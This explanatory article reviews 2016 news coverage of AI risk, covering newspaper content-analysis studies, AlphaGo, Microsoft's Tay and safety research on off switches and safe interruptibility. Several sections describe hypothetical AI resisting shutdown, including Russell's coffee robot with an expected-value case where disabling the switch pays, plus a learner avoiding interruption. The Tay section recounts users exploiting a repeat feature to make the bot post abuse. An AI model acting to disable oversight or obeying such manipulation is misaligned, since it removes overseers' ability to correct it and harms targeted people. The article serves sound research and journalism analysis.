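# AI risk in the press in 2016: AlphaGo, Tay and the White House

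## AI risk in newspapers before 2016, and what counting the articles shows

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular subject of general news in the mid-2010s, and the coverage included stories about AI risk. AI risk means any harm that AI might cause, from biased decisions and lost jobs to human extinction. Reporters had several occasions to write about it in 2016. A program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, a Microsoft chatbot posted racist messages, researchers published several papers on AI safety, and President Barack Obama discussed the dangers in a magazine interview. These stories were about quite different dangers, but reporters tended to put several under one headline.

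Loss of control is the possibility that people can no longer correct or stop a powerful AI system. This danger appears in films and in a serious literature about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Much less capable systems can cause job loss, for example by reading tax forms well enough to replace the people who do that work. Bias means that a system treats some groups of people worse than others, often because the records it learned from reflect the same unequal treatment. Misuse means that a person uses a system that works as designed for a harmful purpose, such as fraud or spying. Weapons that select and attack their own targets overlap with misuse, but diplomats and campaigners address them as a separate issue.

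These harms call for different evidence. A reporter can check a claim of bias against court records and interview a paralegal who has lost a job. In 2016 the debate about loss of control was still about machines that nobody had built, so reporters covering it mostly had to choose whose arguments to report.

Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?*, a column from some time after July 2015, covered most of the list in a few hundred words. It began with AI that rewrites its own software every hour or minute, followed by a car that obeys an order to hurry so literally that its passenger arrives sick and chased by helicopters. It then discussed autonomous weapons and the jobs of store clerks and tax preparers. At most, the self-improving software fits the headline's "uprising". The only interviewee was Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had co-founded the Future of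 Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI.

### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

The warnings that made AI risk famous were about superintelligence. In 2014 Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said he was concerned too. Michael Shermer, a sceptic, still quoted all three men at the start of his March 2017 Scientific American article, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*.

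Musk's tweet recommended *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its best-known example is an AI whose job is to make paperclips. Once it has used up its raw materials, it takes whatever atoms are in reach, including those in people. Unlike the machines in the films, it doesn't need to hate anyone to do this.

Shermer also collected the replies. Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering in Bristol, had objected in 2014 that disaster would happen only if people built human-level AI, it came to understand itself, improved itself and started to consume resources, and nobody managed to pull the plug. Andrew Ng, of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Winfield's conditions make disaster improbable only if they are uncertain and roughly independent, and a machine that can improve itself may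 well be hard to unplug. The dispute did not address jobs, bias or weapons.

In January 2015, after a three-day meeting of about 70 researchers in Puerto Rico, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on making AI "robust and beneficial". The institute had invited no reporters to the meeting. The letter was mildly worded, and its signatories wanted research that would bring the benefits of AI while avoiding "potential pitfalls". CNET and BBC News presented it as a call to protect humanity from machines and to rein in AI research. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked both stories within days. Neither story quoted anyone who had helped to write the letter. The magazine complained that reporters in general turned to Musk and Hawking instead, who were not AI researchers.

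Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, told Popular Science that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence" and that the letter was partly an attempt to calm things down. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, told the magazine she was alarmed that the coverage had focused almost entirely on that angle.

Then Musk announced a $10 million gift for the institute to distribute as research funding, and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The magazine added an update conceding that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence, a subject that already had its own section in the letter's companion document. The complaint was therefore fair as a criticism of emphasis and thoroughness, but the accusation that journalists were "lying" went well beyond the evidence.

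### The events of 2016

- March 9–15: AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go, a result that the AI Index (2017) lists among the milestones of AI.
- March 23–24: Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day.
- May 3: The White House announced a series of public workshops on AI.
- May 23: The newsroom ProPublica published "Machine Bias", on software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending.
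- June: Scientific American published an essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on whether to fear "supersmart robots".
- Early June: Newspapers picked up a paper on interrupting AI systems as the story of a "big red button".
- June 21: Researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley posted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- September 28: Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI.
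- October: The White House published its report on the future of AI, and Wired its interview with Obama.
- December 20: The White House published a further report, on automation and the economy.

### Thirty years of The New York Times

Researchers use content analysis to test whether AI coverage was generally alarmist, which one misreported open letter cannot show. They label a sample of articles by fixed rules and count the labels. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) took every article that The New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million in all, and kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

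Three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then read each paragraph. Each worker rated how closely the paragraph related to AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future, both on five-point scales, and answered yes or no for each item on a list of hopes and concerns. The concerns included lost jobs, military uses, AI without ethics, and loss of control, with the films *Terminator* and *Ex Machina* as examples of the last, but the list had no separate entry for bias.

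Fast and Horvitz kept only paragraphs with an average relevance above 3 and grouped them by article. They classed an article as optimistic if its average attitude was above 3 and pessimistic if it was below. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years, and the number of both kinds grew rapidly after 2009, as did AI coverage overall. They counted an article as raising a concern if at least one of its paragraphs was labelled with it. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Fears for jobs also rose sharply.

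The optimism and the growing fear are compatible. An article about a hospital system can be cheerful apart from one paragraph on machines getting out of control, and mentions of a rare worry can triple without becoming common.

The reliability of the tripling depends on the labelling. The three workers often disagreed about whether a paragraph expressed a concern, so Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many votes a label needed. They checked the options on one concern, military uses, by reading every paragraph that at least one worker had ticked. Precision is the share of labelled paragraphs that express the concern, and recall is the share of paragraphs expressing the concern that get labelled.

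| Votes needed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Fast and Horvitz settled for one worker's vote because many of the concerns were so rare that a stricter rule would have left little to count. The recall in the top row is perfect by construction, because the check left out any paragraph that all three workers missed, so they call the figure a proxy.

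The precision of 0.81 is less reassuring for loss of control than for killer drones, which are easy to recognise. It is much more subjective whether a remark about machines that "make decisions" expresses a fear of losing control. The whole corpus held only 231 mentions of that fear, fewer than eight a year, and about 44 of them would be false positives if the same precision applied. In the 1980s, a few paragraphs more or less could change the baseline, and therefore the multiple by which mentions rose. But a steady error rate would inflate early and late years alike and would not produce a rise by itself, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than its size.

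Fast and Horvitz also trained a classifier on their labels and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015, where mentions of loss of control rose in much the same way. This gives some outside support for the recent increase, but not for the comparison with the 1980s.

The study is of little use for understanding 2016. Its articles stop in May, so they cover the Go match and Tay but predate the June safety papers and the White House reports. The results are yearly figures, which hide any jump in March. The labels show only that a paragraph contains a concern, not whether the reporter had the facts right.

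### Five newspapers and 399 articles

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, searched The New York Times, The Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times, USA Today and the New York Post for "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to mid-September 2018, a period that includes all of 2016. They also looked at frames, the angles from which stories present their subject. They checked whether a story dwelt on individuals or on society at large, and whether it reported a single event or a broader theme. Their figures for the five papers add up to 2,211 articles. About two-thirds of these (1,475) came from The New York Times, so the study largely re-examines the newspaper that Fast and Horvitz had studied. The printed total is 2,485, which is too high by exactly the number of Los Angeles Times articles (274), so perhaps they counted that paper twice.

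They sampled 399 of these articles, in proportion to the number from each newspaper and year, and trained three graduate students to code them. The students recorded the topics, sources, and kinds of benefit and risk in each article, and rated on a three-point scale how specifically it discussed each benefit or risk.

Chuan and colleagues report that 52.9% of the articles mentioned at least one benefit and 47.6% at least one risk. Elsewhere in the paper, they sort the same articles into risks only (89), benefits only (96), both (99) and neither (115). By that count, 195 articles (48.9%) mentioned benefits and 188 (47.1%) mentioned risks. The difference is only seven articles, so it is fairer to call the two about even.

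The sources were much more lopsided. People from companies appeared in 64.7% of the articles and scientists in 29.1%. Similarly, nearly 60% of the articles in a 2018 UK count were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

Reporters gave more detail about misuse, ethical problems, lost jobs, privacy and the technical shortcomings of AI than about any of its benefits. They were vaguer about threats to human existence and runaway AI, surely in part because nobody could point to a case. But a reporter who wanted to explain how people might lose control of AI could have used Bostrom's paperclip example, which is detailed enough. Threat was the main topic of 34 articles, about one in twelve, and half of those also mentioned benefits.

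Chuan and colleagues give no separate risk figures for 2016, but the size of that year's sample can be calculated. They report that business was the main topic of 28 articles from 2016, or 41.8% of that year's total, which implies a total of 67. The same calculation gives 67 articles for the seven years up to 2015, 123 for 2017 and 142 for 2018, and the four figures add up to the full sample of 399. About a sixth of the sample therefore dates from 2016 and two-thirds from the next two years, so the overall percentages mostly reflect coverage in 2017 and 2018.

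With 67 articles, the margin of error on a share near one half is about 12 percentage points in either direction, so only a drastic change in coverage would be detectable. The sample averages five or six articles a month and may not include any stories about Tay.

*AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) tracks the tone of articles month by month through 2016, using TrendKite, a commercial service whose software classes articles as positive, negative or neutral. The share of positive articles rose from 12% in January 2016 to 30% in July and stayed near 30% afterwards. A year earlier, the same project had found that positive articles dipped in the second half of 2016 and negative ones increased slightly, according to a summary by the World Economic Forum (2017). For the later edition, Shoham and colleagues adjusted the search to remove a source that had contributed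 a disproportionate number of irrelevant negative articles. That may well be why the dip disappeared, and it is a reason to be wary of the smaller movements in either version. Tone is also a poor guide to risk, because a delighted report on AlphaGo would probably count as positive whatever it implied about control.

### Tone since 2016

Later counts disagree about tone, largely because they cover different kinds of outlet. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (Jain and Ranganathan, 2025) used sentiment software on 22,230 articles from ten technology sites. The number of articles jumped in January 2016, two months before the Go match. The study included only articles that each site had filed under its own AI heading, so new headings, as well as new interest, may have contributed to the jump. Positive and negative sentiment were about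 equal in 2017, the least positive year of the series. Since late 2022, both have risen while neutral wording has declined.

The tone of AI coverage in general US outlets has changed only slightly. Paluch (2026), in *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, scored 14,752 articles with word lists and found that tone fell by about 0.03 standard deviations a year, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation over seven years. Language about the future became more hopeful at a similar pace. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three leading US dailies were cautious on the whole and focused more on current uses than on speculative futures. The tone was warmer where developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools, so it matters somewhat that the older counts found heavy use of company sources.

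Business coverage and headlines look more positive. In the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), coders judged 47% of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies to be positive. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a study of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, classified 18.3% as positive and 5.1% as negative.

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared AI coverage with other news, which the older studies had not done. They used language models to judge 8,924 AI articles from 2022 to 2024 and 4,000 articles on other subjects from the same 12 news organisations. In North America 33.1% of the AI articles were negative, against 12.8% to 14.7% in China, India and the Middle East. However, 40.8% of the North American articles on other subjects were negative, so AI coverage there was less negative than other news. North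 American AI stories were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman allowed for the generally darker tone. Fast and Horvitz had the other 3 million articles of The New York Times on file, but their workers labelled only the paragraphs on AI and robots, so it is impossible to tell from their figures whether fear of AI was growing or the newspaper was becoming more negative about everything.

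## How the press reported AlphaGo's win and Microsoft's Tay

Judging how well reporters understood an event requires comparing individual stories with the facts, and the two big AI events of March 2016, AlphaGo's win and Tay's release, are both well documented. The danger described in the AlphaGo stories was mostly loss of control and, less often, lost jobs. The harm from Tay was abuse of real people, posted from a Microsoft account.

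### AlphaGo and human control

Go is a game for two players, who take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Programs usually play board games by search, which means trying each move, each reply to it and so on, then choosing the line of play with the best outcome. Go has far too many possible lines to search this way. The Future of Life Institute's (2016) estimates of the number of possible move sequences come to a 124-digit number for chess and a 360-digit number for Go.

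AlphaGo narrowed the search with neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. One network learned from a large collection of human games to predict likely next moves, and another learned to estimate who was winning in a given position. The program then improved by playing millions of games against itself, using reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for winning. During a match, it searched only the sequences of moves that the networks rated as promising.

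Most researchers had thought a program that could beat the best Go players was about ten years away. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, told Conn (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, that they had assumed the methods that worked in chess would do much less well in Go. They had also assumed that a program would have to split the board into parts, as people do, and then put its analysis back together. But in October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. DeepMind then arranged the match against Lee Sedol in Seoul, where AlphaGo won four of the five games, losing only the fourth.

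AlphaGo's third win, on March 12, settled the match, and the news agency AFP sent out two stories that day. One, which ran in The Jordan Times as *Game over! Computer wins series against Go champion* (2016), gave the score, the length of the game and Lee's record. In the other, *Rise of the Machines*, Le Roux (2016) asked experts what the result meant. The story opened with their view that AlphaGo's victory "highlights the need to keep Artificial Intelligence under human control".

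Le Roux quoted three experts on the result. Russell said that faster progress than expected "makes the question of the long-term outcome more urgent", and called for a new discipline of research to keep powerful AI under human control. Anders Sandberg, who studies future technology at Oxford, said the win was "not the beginning of the end of humanity", at least if people aimed for safe AI as well as capable AI. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI specialist in Paris, said "I don't see why we would speak about fears", and spoke instead of hopes for health and space exploration.

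The opening sentence therefore fits Russell and, with a qualification, Sandberg, but not Ganascia. His dissent comes late, after three items unrelated to Go: a passage on hostile machines enslaving humanity, a warning from Stephen Hawking and a picture caption about the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Sandberg's most interesting remark comes last. He said that the AI that changes the world goes unnoticed as mere automation, in internet traffic, logistics and stock trading, and that this was "the underlying flood we should be watching".

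AFP had used the same approach before the first game. Its preview, *Game over?* (Le Roux and Mollard, 2016), opened with the prospect of machines "smarter than humans within decades". Its closing paragraphs gave Ganascia's view that machines might never reproduce common sense or humour.

Most coverage of the games themselves expressed no alarm. The American Go Association collected headlines after game one from The New York Times, The Guardian, CNBC and others, and they were mostly about a contest or a milestone. The alarm came in the follow-up pieces, where reporters need something to write about besides the result.

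### What a win at Go implied about other AI

The match supported Russell's point about timing better than it supported AFP's headline. AlphaGo won about ten years earlier than experts had predicted, which is a good reason to distrust other forecasts that powerful AI is far off.

But Russell also told Conn that "there isn't anything really radically new" in AlphaGo's design. The idea of searching a tree of moves dates from 1913, neural networks from the 1940s and reinforcement learning from the 1950s. By 1959 Arthur Samuel had a program that learned to play checkers. DeepMind had combined the old methods in a new way and run them on more computing power than anyone had used before.

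This can be read as reassuring or worrying. Viktoriya Krakovna, of the Future of Life Institute, argued that if existing components can do this much, fewer breakthroughs may remain before general AI. Russell's disappointment supports the more reassuring reading. He had hoped that Go would force researchers to invent a method for breaking a problem into parts, because an AI in the real world would probably need one. AlphaGo won without it, so the match was no evidence that anyone was close to finding it. Unlike running a hospital, Go also has fixed rules, a fully visible board and a clear winner, which is why a program can practise on it millions of times.

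The match also gave no evidence about whether people could control more capable AI. AlphaGo did not resist correction or pursue any goal beyond the game. Russell made a separate argument elsewhere that year that a more capable system might do so, but AFP's report left out that reasoning and gave only the conclusion.

Reporters also disagreed about what kind of machine had won. Banks (2016), in *Go wins for Google AI program*, credited "the brute force of computation", though Go is too large for brute force. At the other extreme, the Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player* concluded from a single game that AI "can mimic human reasoning and intuition". Google's co-founder Sergey Brin encouraged this view by telling journalists that AlphaGo "actually does have an intuition". The word is a fair nickname for a network's quick estimate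 of a position, but it misleads readers who take it to mean a general human faculty.

### Shock in South Korea

New Scientist reported on March 15 that the match had "put the nation into shock". AzVision's *How victory for Google* (2016) reprinted the article, in which Jeong Ahram, the Go correspondent for a large Korean daily, said Koreans were afraid AI would "destroy human history and human culture". The article's other evidence of fear was worried messages from the reporter's Korean friends, a philosopher's comment that machines had entered human territory, and two Korean headlines. One headline was "The 'Horrifying Evolution' of Artificial Intelligence", and the other described an AI "phobia" spreading after AlphaGo's victory.

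That is weak evidence for a claim about a whole country, but other outlets repeated the claim. Gizmodo's *AlphaGo's Domination Has South Korea Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence* was based mainly on New Scientist's story. Conn wrote on March 22 that "according to news reports" many South Koreans now feared AI even more. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* later reused the "shock", a headline, and Jeong's remark about people drinking after Lee's first defeat.

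Other reports describe a more mixed mood. In the Los Angeles Times' *The King of Go meets his match in a computer* (2016), the president of the American Go Association spoke of "sadness and introspection", which is not quite fear. A columnist in The Korea Times (2016) thought the match might mark a point of no return, but also wrote that many Koreans seemed flattered that one of their own was representing humanity. Even Gizmodo mentioned that adults and children were flocking to Go schools.

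There is some better evidence that the fear was real for some people. *Us vs. Them* (2017), a human–computer interaction conference paper, reports interviews with 22 people about the match. The participants tended to speak of AlphaGo as an "other", as if it were comparable to a person, and dreaded it as a potential threat to human existence. Interviews like these can show how people think about a machine, but 22 of them cannot show how common the dread was or whether the news coverage caused it.

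The South Korean government responded on March 17, two days after the last game, by announcing that it would spend 1 trillion won ($840 million) on AI research over five years, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*. The plan included support for a new research centre. Samsung, Hyundai Motor and four other companies were each to contribute about 3 billion won, as Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea* reported.

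Gizmodo's joking headline, *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*, presented the country's plan to compete in AI as a defence against it. President Park Geun-hye said South Korea was "ironically lucky" that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI "before it is too late", by which she meant too late to compete. The government followed up with a plan to train 6,500 experts in new industries, according to Korea Exposé.

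The alarm in Korea probably had more to do with the loser being a national hero who had predicted an easy win than with the importance of Go there. New Scientist had suggested that the defeat hurt more where Go is central to the culture, but Go also matters greatly in China, where the press was more likely than the American press to present AlphaGo as non-threatening.

Lee has since become more worried about AI, though not about machines seizing control. "It may not be a happy ending," he told students and parents in Seoul in 2024, The Decoder reported. He complained that people no longer admire creativity and originality as they once did, and he was advising his daughter to choose a field that AI could not easily take over.

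### The British Science Association's poll

A British opinion poll came out in the same week as the match. YouGov had collected more than 2,000 responses for the British Science Association, a charity that promotes science. Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) appeared on March 11, two days after the first game, so most of the answers probably predate AlphaGo's win.

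Conn put the poll next to the match and wrote that 60% of the public "fear that AI will take over jobs" and 36% "fear AI will destroy humanity". The association's own wording, which Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reproduced, was milder:

| | The association's summary | Conn's version |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Robots or AI programs will lead to fewer jobs within ten years | Fear that AI will take over jobs |
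| 36% | AI poses a threat to the long-term survival of humanity | Fear that AI will destroy humanity |

A person can expect fewer jobs without being afraid, and a threat to survival is only a possibility. With about 2,000 answers, the sampling error is only around two percentage points, so the wording of the questions matters more than sampling error. Robohub complained that the association had not linked to the full survey, so readers could not check the questions.

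The other answers do not suggest a general dread of machines. Although 62% would not trust robots to fly commercial aircraft, 70% wanted them to monitor crops and 49% wanted them to help elderly or disabled people at home. The expectation of job losses has lasted. In a 2026 survey by King's College London, 57% of the public thought AI would lead to widespread unemployment, a more severe outcome than fewer jobs.

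Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist at Columbia University, told Conn that when people stir up fear of future AI, "we miss all the things that are happening today", such as bias, insecure systems and the loss of privacy. She also thought such coverage makes technology appear to develop on its own, even though people choose what to build.

Elish's second point holds for the AFP story, which presents "unchecked AI development" as something that happens without anyone deciding anything. The first point is harder to establish because it assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. ProPublica's investigation of biased risk scores appeared two months later and became one of the best-known AI stories of the year. Reporters had a present-day harm to cover even sooner, because Microsoft released Tay the day after Conn's article appeared.

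### Tay's sixteen hours

Tay was a chatbot that wrote on Twitter like an American woman aged 18 to 24. Microsoft based it on the technology behind XiaoIce, its chatbot with millions of users in China, and trained it partly on the banter of improvisational comedians. On March 23, the day Tay launched, Fortune (2016) wrote that it would get smarter the more people talked to it, and noted that such bots were still research projects.

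Users soon discovered that they could tell Tay to repeat what they typed. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes what followed. People on the message boards 4chan and 8chan shared screenshots and explained how to use the repeat feature to make the bot post racist statements. Others used its ability to comment on pictures to draw out remarks about Hitler. Tay also abused Zoe Quinn, a game designer who was already a target of online harassment. Microsoft took the bot offline after sixteen hours. Tay posted more than 93,000 tweets in all.

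Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised on March 25 in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He was "deeply sorry" for the tweets, which he attributed to "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He wrote that Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. The bot returned on March 30 but misbehaved again, and Microsoft quickly withdrew it.

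### A bad machine, cruel users or careless developers

Some writers presented Tay as a machine that turned bad. Motherboard described its transformation into the "Hitler-loving AI of all our nightmares", and a writer on Public Radio Tulsa's site (2016) joked about having chatted with the bot "blissfully unaware of her nefarious allegiances". Others blamed cruel users. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* said trolls had "corrupted" the bot.

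Specialists were more inclined to blame the developers. Joanna Bryson, a researcher in AI ethics, thought that Microsoft "certainly should have known better" because Tay fell short of the state of the art, but in *Bot authoring is not tool building* (2016) she credited the company with taking responsibility for its mistake. An essay on Ftrain argued that people in machine learning forget that their data come from a "deeply flawed world". Quinn thought that designers have already failed if they don't ask how someone could use their product to hurt people.

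Tay would post whatever a stranger dictated, so those tweets were not its opinions, and the facts do not suggest that it had bad intentions. It did produce some offensive replies of its own, but Neowin noted that people shared the tweets widely without context, so readers often could not tell the bot's own replies from dictated ones. Microsoft switched Tay off within a day, so this was not a clear case of loss of control, although correcting the bot proved harder.

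Malicious users and careless design are both needed to explain what happened, though Microsoft could change only the design. Messages on 4chan and 8chan show people organising the abuse. XiaoIce had run on similar code in China without comparable trouble, which also suggests that the users and the platform made the difference. But Microsoft chose Twitter, where harassment was notorious by 2016, and a function that repeats any sentence in public obviously invites abuse. The failed return on March 30 is the most damaging fact for the company, because by then it knew what users would try.

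Neff and Nagy found a similar split among the public. They collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and sorted them by theme. Some portrayed Tay as a victim whose behaviour reflected human nastiness, while others portrayed it as a threat and mentioned *Terminator* and its murderous computer network, Skynet. Neff and Nagy did not report how many tweets fit each theme. They found neither view satisfactory and argued that a chatbot's behaviour results from both its design and how people use it.

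Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019), in *Tay is you*, coded 56 stories about Tay from Spanish and international news sites. Twitter users got the blame in 40% of the stories and Microsoft in 17%, while 14% described a failure of the machine-learning code. The sample is small and, by its stated dates, begins in April, after the first wave of reports.

Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues concluded that the press had adopted Microsoft's version of events. That is partly unfair, because people did organise to abuse the bot, and reporting this did not show bias towards the company. The criticism is stronger for what the stories left out. A third of them portrayed Tay itself as the victim, describing it as a human being or a "baby robot" harmed by bullies. Only 12% mentioned harm to the people the tweets had insulted, such as Jews, black people and women.

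## How safety research became news: Russell's essay, the "big red button" and Concrete Problems

In June 2016 Stuart Russell's Scientific American essay *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* explained to general readers the reasoning that AFP had omitted. Two technical papers on related problems came out the same month and, unusually, became news. One was about interrupting robots and, like Russell's essay, dealt with loss of control. The other, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, covered many kinds of accidents.

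### Russell's coffee robot

Russell called Hollywood's picture of machines that spontaneously turn evil "just silly". He thought the real danger was a machine that is extremely good at achieving something people don't want. Suppose a robot's only instruction is to fetch coffee. Though nobody programmed it to value its own survival, it has a reason to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere, because it can't fetch the coffee once someone has switched it off.

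Some researchers had proposed sealing such a machine behind a firewall and using it only to answer questions. Russell replied that nobody has yet built a firewall that keeps out ordinary humans. To those who would simply switch the machine off, he answered that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that too. He suggested designing machines on three principles instead:

1. The machine's only purpose is to realise human values as fully as possible. It has no goals of its own and no drive to protect itself.
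2. It starts out uncertain what those values are, and may never become completely certain.
3. It learns about them by observing the choices people make.

This uncertainty gives the robot a reason to leave its off switch working. Russell gave no figures, but invented ones show how this works. Suppose a household robot believes its plan is 70% likely to be worth 10 points to its owner and 30% likely to be worth −20. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, the average result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point. If it leaves the switch alone and the owner stops the plan whenever it is a bad one, the average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points, so the robot serves its owner better by keeping the switch. A robot that is certain its plan is good expects no benefit from the switch and lacks this reason to keep it.

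The result depends on the owner pressing the switch at the right times. An owner who stopped half of all plans at random would bring the average down to 0.5 points, and then the robot would do better to disable the switch. Russell did not discuss this case, but he conceded that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, so their choices don't always reflect their values. Their values also conflict, and a robot should neither help nor imitate those who are "just plain evil".

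Russell still thought the problem could be solved. Machines could learn from the written and filmed record of what people do and how others react. Manufacturers would also have a strong commercial motive, since one domestic robot that cooked the family cat for dinner would ruin the industry. He estimated that there were "probably decades" left to prepare for superintelligence, but he warned against relying on experts who said it would never come. His example was the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example is a good argument against certainty, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence is close.

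Heath's *We Can't Prevent AI Changing the World, but We Can Stop Robots Cooking Cats* (2016), published on the technology news site TechRepublic, put the cat in its headline. The headline is silly but faithful to the example, in which the robot has no malice and cooks the cat because it poorly understands what people value. In August Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley. Its website lists Heath's article among its news, along with Dafoe and Russell's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which contributed to a dispute that autumn over what AI experts believed.

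### The robot that learned to stay indoors

The off switch made far bigger news in early June with *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They assumed that an operator has a working button and that the designer has chosen the right rewards, and asked what a robot trained by reinforcement learning will learn from being interrupted.

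In their example, a warehouse robot can stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1, because carrying matters more. But it rains half the time. When it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, and the robot gets nothing. If the robot does one job a day and only that day's reward counts, the averages are:

| | Sorting inside | Carrying from outside |
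|---|---|---|
| Nobody interrupts | 0.6 | 1 |
| Someone interrupts whenever it rains | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The robot learns to stay inside, even though carrying is still the more important job and the person only wanted to keep it dry. In other situations, a robot could disable the button to protect its reward. Deleting the interrupted episodes from the robot's training data does not reliably fix the problem, because the deletion can introduce another bias.

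Orseau and Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if people can stop it repeatedly without it learning to avoid or seek interruptions. They treated an interruption as a temporary takeover of the agent's behaviour, rather than as an event in its environment, such as rain. Whether the agent still learns to avoid or seek interruptions depends on its learning method.

Q-learning, a standard method, values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next, whether or not the robot actually takes it. Once the robot is outside, the best available action is to carry a box, which is worth 1. Going outside therefore keeps its value of 1 however often someone makes the robot stop. Sarsa, another standard method, uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next. The forced stops therefore lower the value of going outside to 0.5, and the robot stays inside.

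Orseau and Armstrong fixed Sarsa with a small change that makes it learn, after an interruption, from an action the robot would have chosen for itself. They could not say whether all methods could be fixed so easily. They were unsure, for example, about policy search, which adjusts a robot's behaviour directly.

The guarantee has a drawback that would have made a good news story. To learn properly, a robot has to keep trying every action in every situation, and constant interruptions could prevent this. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the robot sometimes ignore the button, with a probability that shrinks towards zero as it learns. Under one of their schedules, the chance that the button fails at a given step is a constant divided by the logarithm of the number of steps so far. After a million steps, that is about 7% if the constant is 1, and under 1% if it is 0.1. An operator who kept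 pressing would soon interrupt the robot, but most readers would imagine an emergency stop that always works the first time.

Orseau and Armstrong also proved that even an idealised learner, too powerful for any real computer to run, can be made safely interruptible. They offered this as a counterexample to warnings from Nick Bostrom and other writers that a superintelligent agent might resist shutdown because shutdown would reduce its expected reward. The proof shows that great intelligence does not make resistance inevitable, but it applies to an agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. It therefore gives little reassurance about Russell's coffee robot, which foresees the interruption and plans around it.

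The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Armstrong was a research associate, described the result as progress on one part of a larger problem called corrigibility. A corrigible agent helps its operators correct or replace it instead of resisting them.

### How the button became an invention

Many reporters presented the button as Google's invention. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) cites headlines in which Business Insider announced that Google "has developed" a big red button, Newsweek that it "could save the world", and Wired that it could prevent "an AI uprising". Newsweek's article described Bostrom's fear of a machine that nobody can switch off, then presented the button as Google's way to prevent this. But Orseau and Armstrong had only assumed that such a button existed,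 and their results were about learning.

Popular Science's *Google Considers Making A "Big Red Button" To Stop Dangerous A.I.* made the same mistake, giving "A big red button" as the study's conclusion. It said the machine "would need to be tricked" into thinking it should stop, which seems to misread Orseau and Armstrong's remark that an interrupted agent looks as if it "decides" to behave differently. The interruption actually overrides the agent's choice. The magazine did admit that much of the research was speculative, and it suggested that a sufficiently advanced AI could read the study and remove the mechanism, a reasonable objection and more than most of the coverage offered. Still, the magazine had itself attacked CNET and BBC News a year earlier for sensationalising an open letter.

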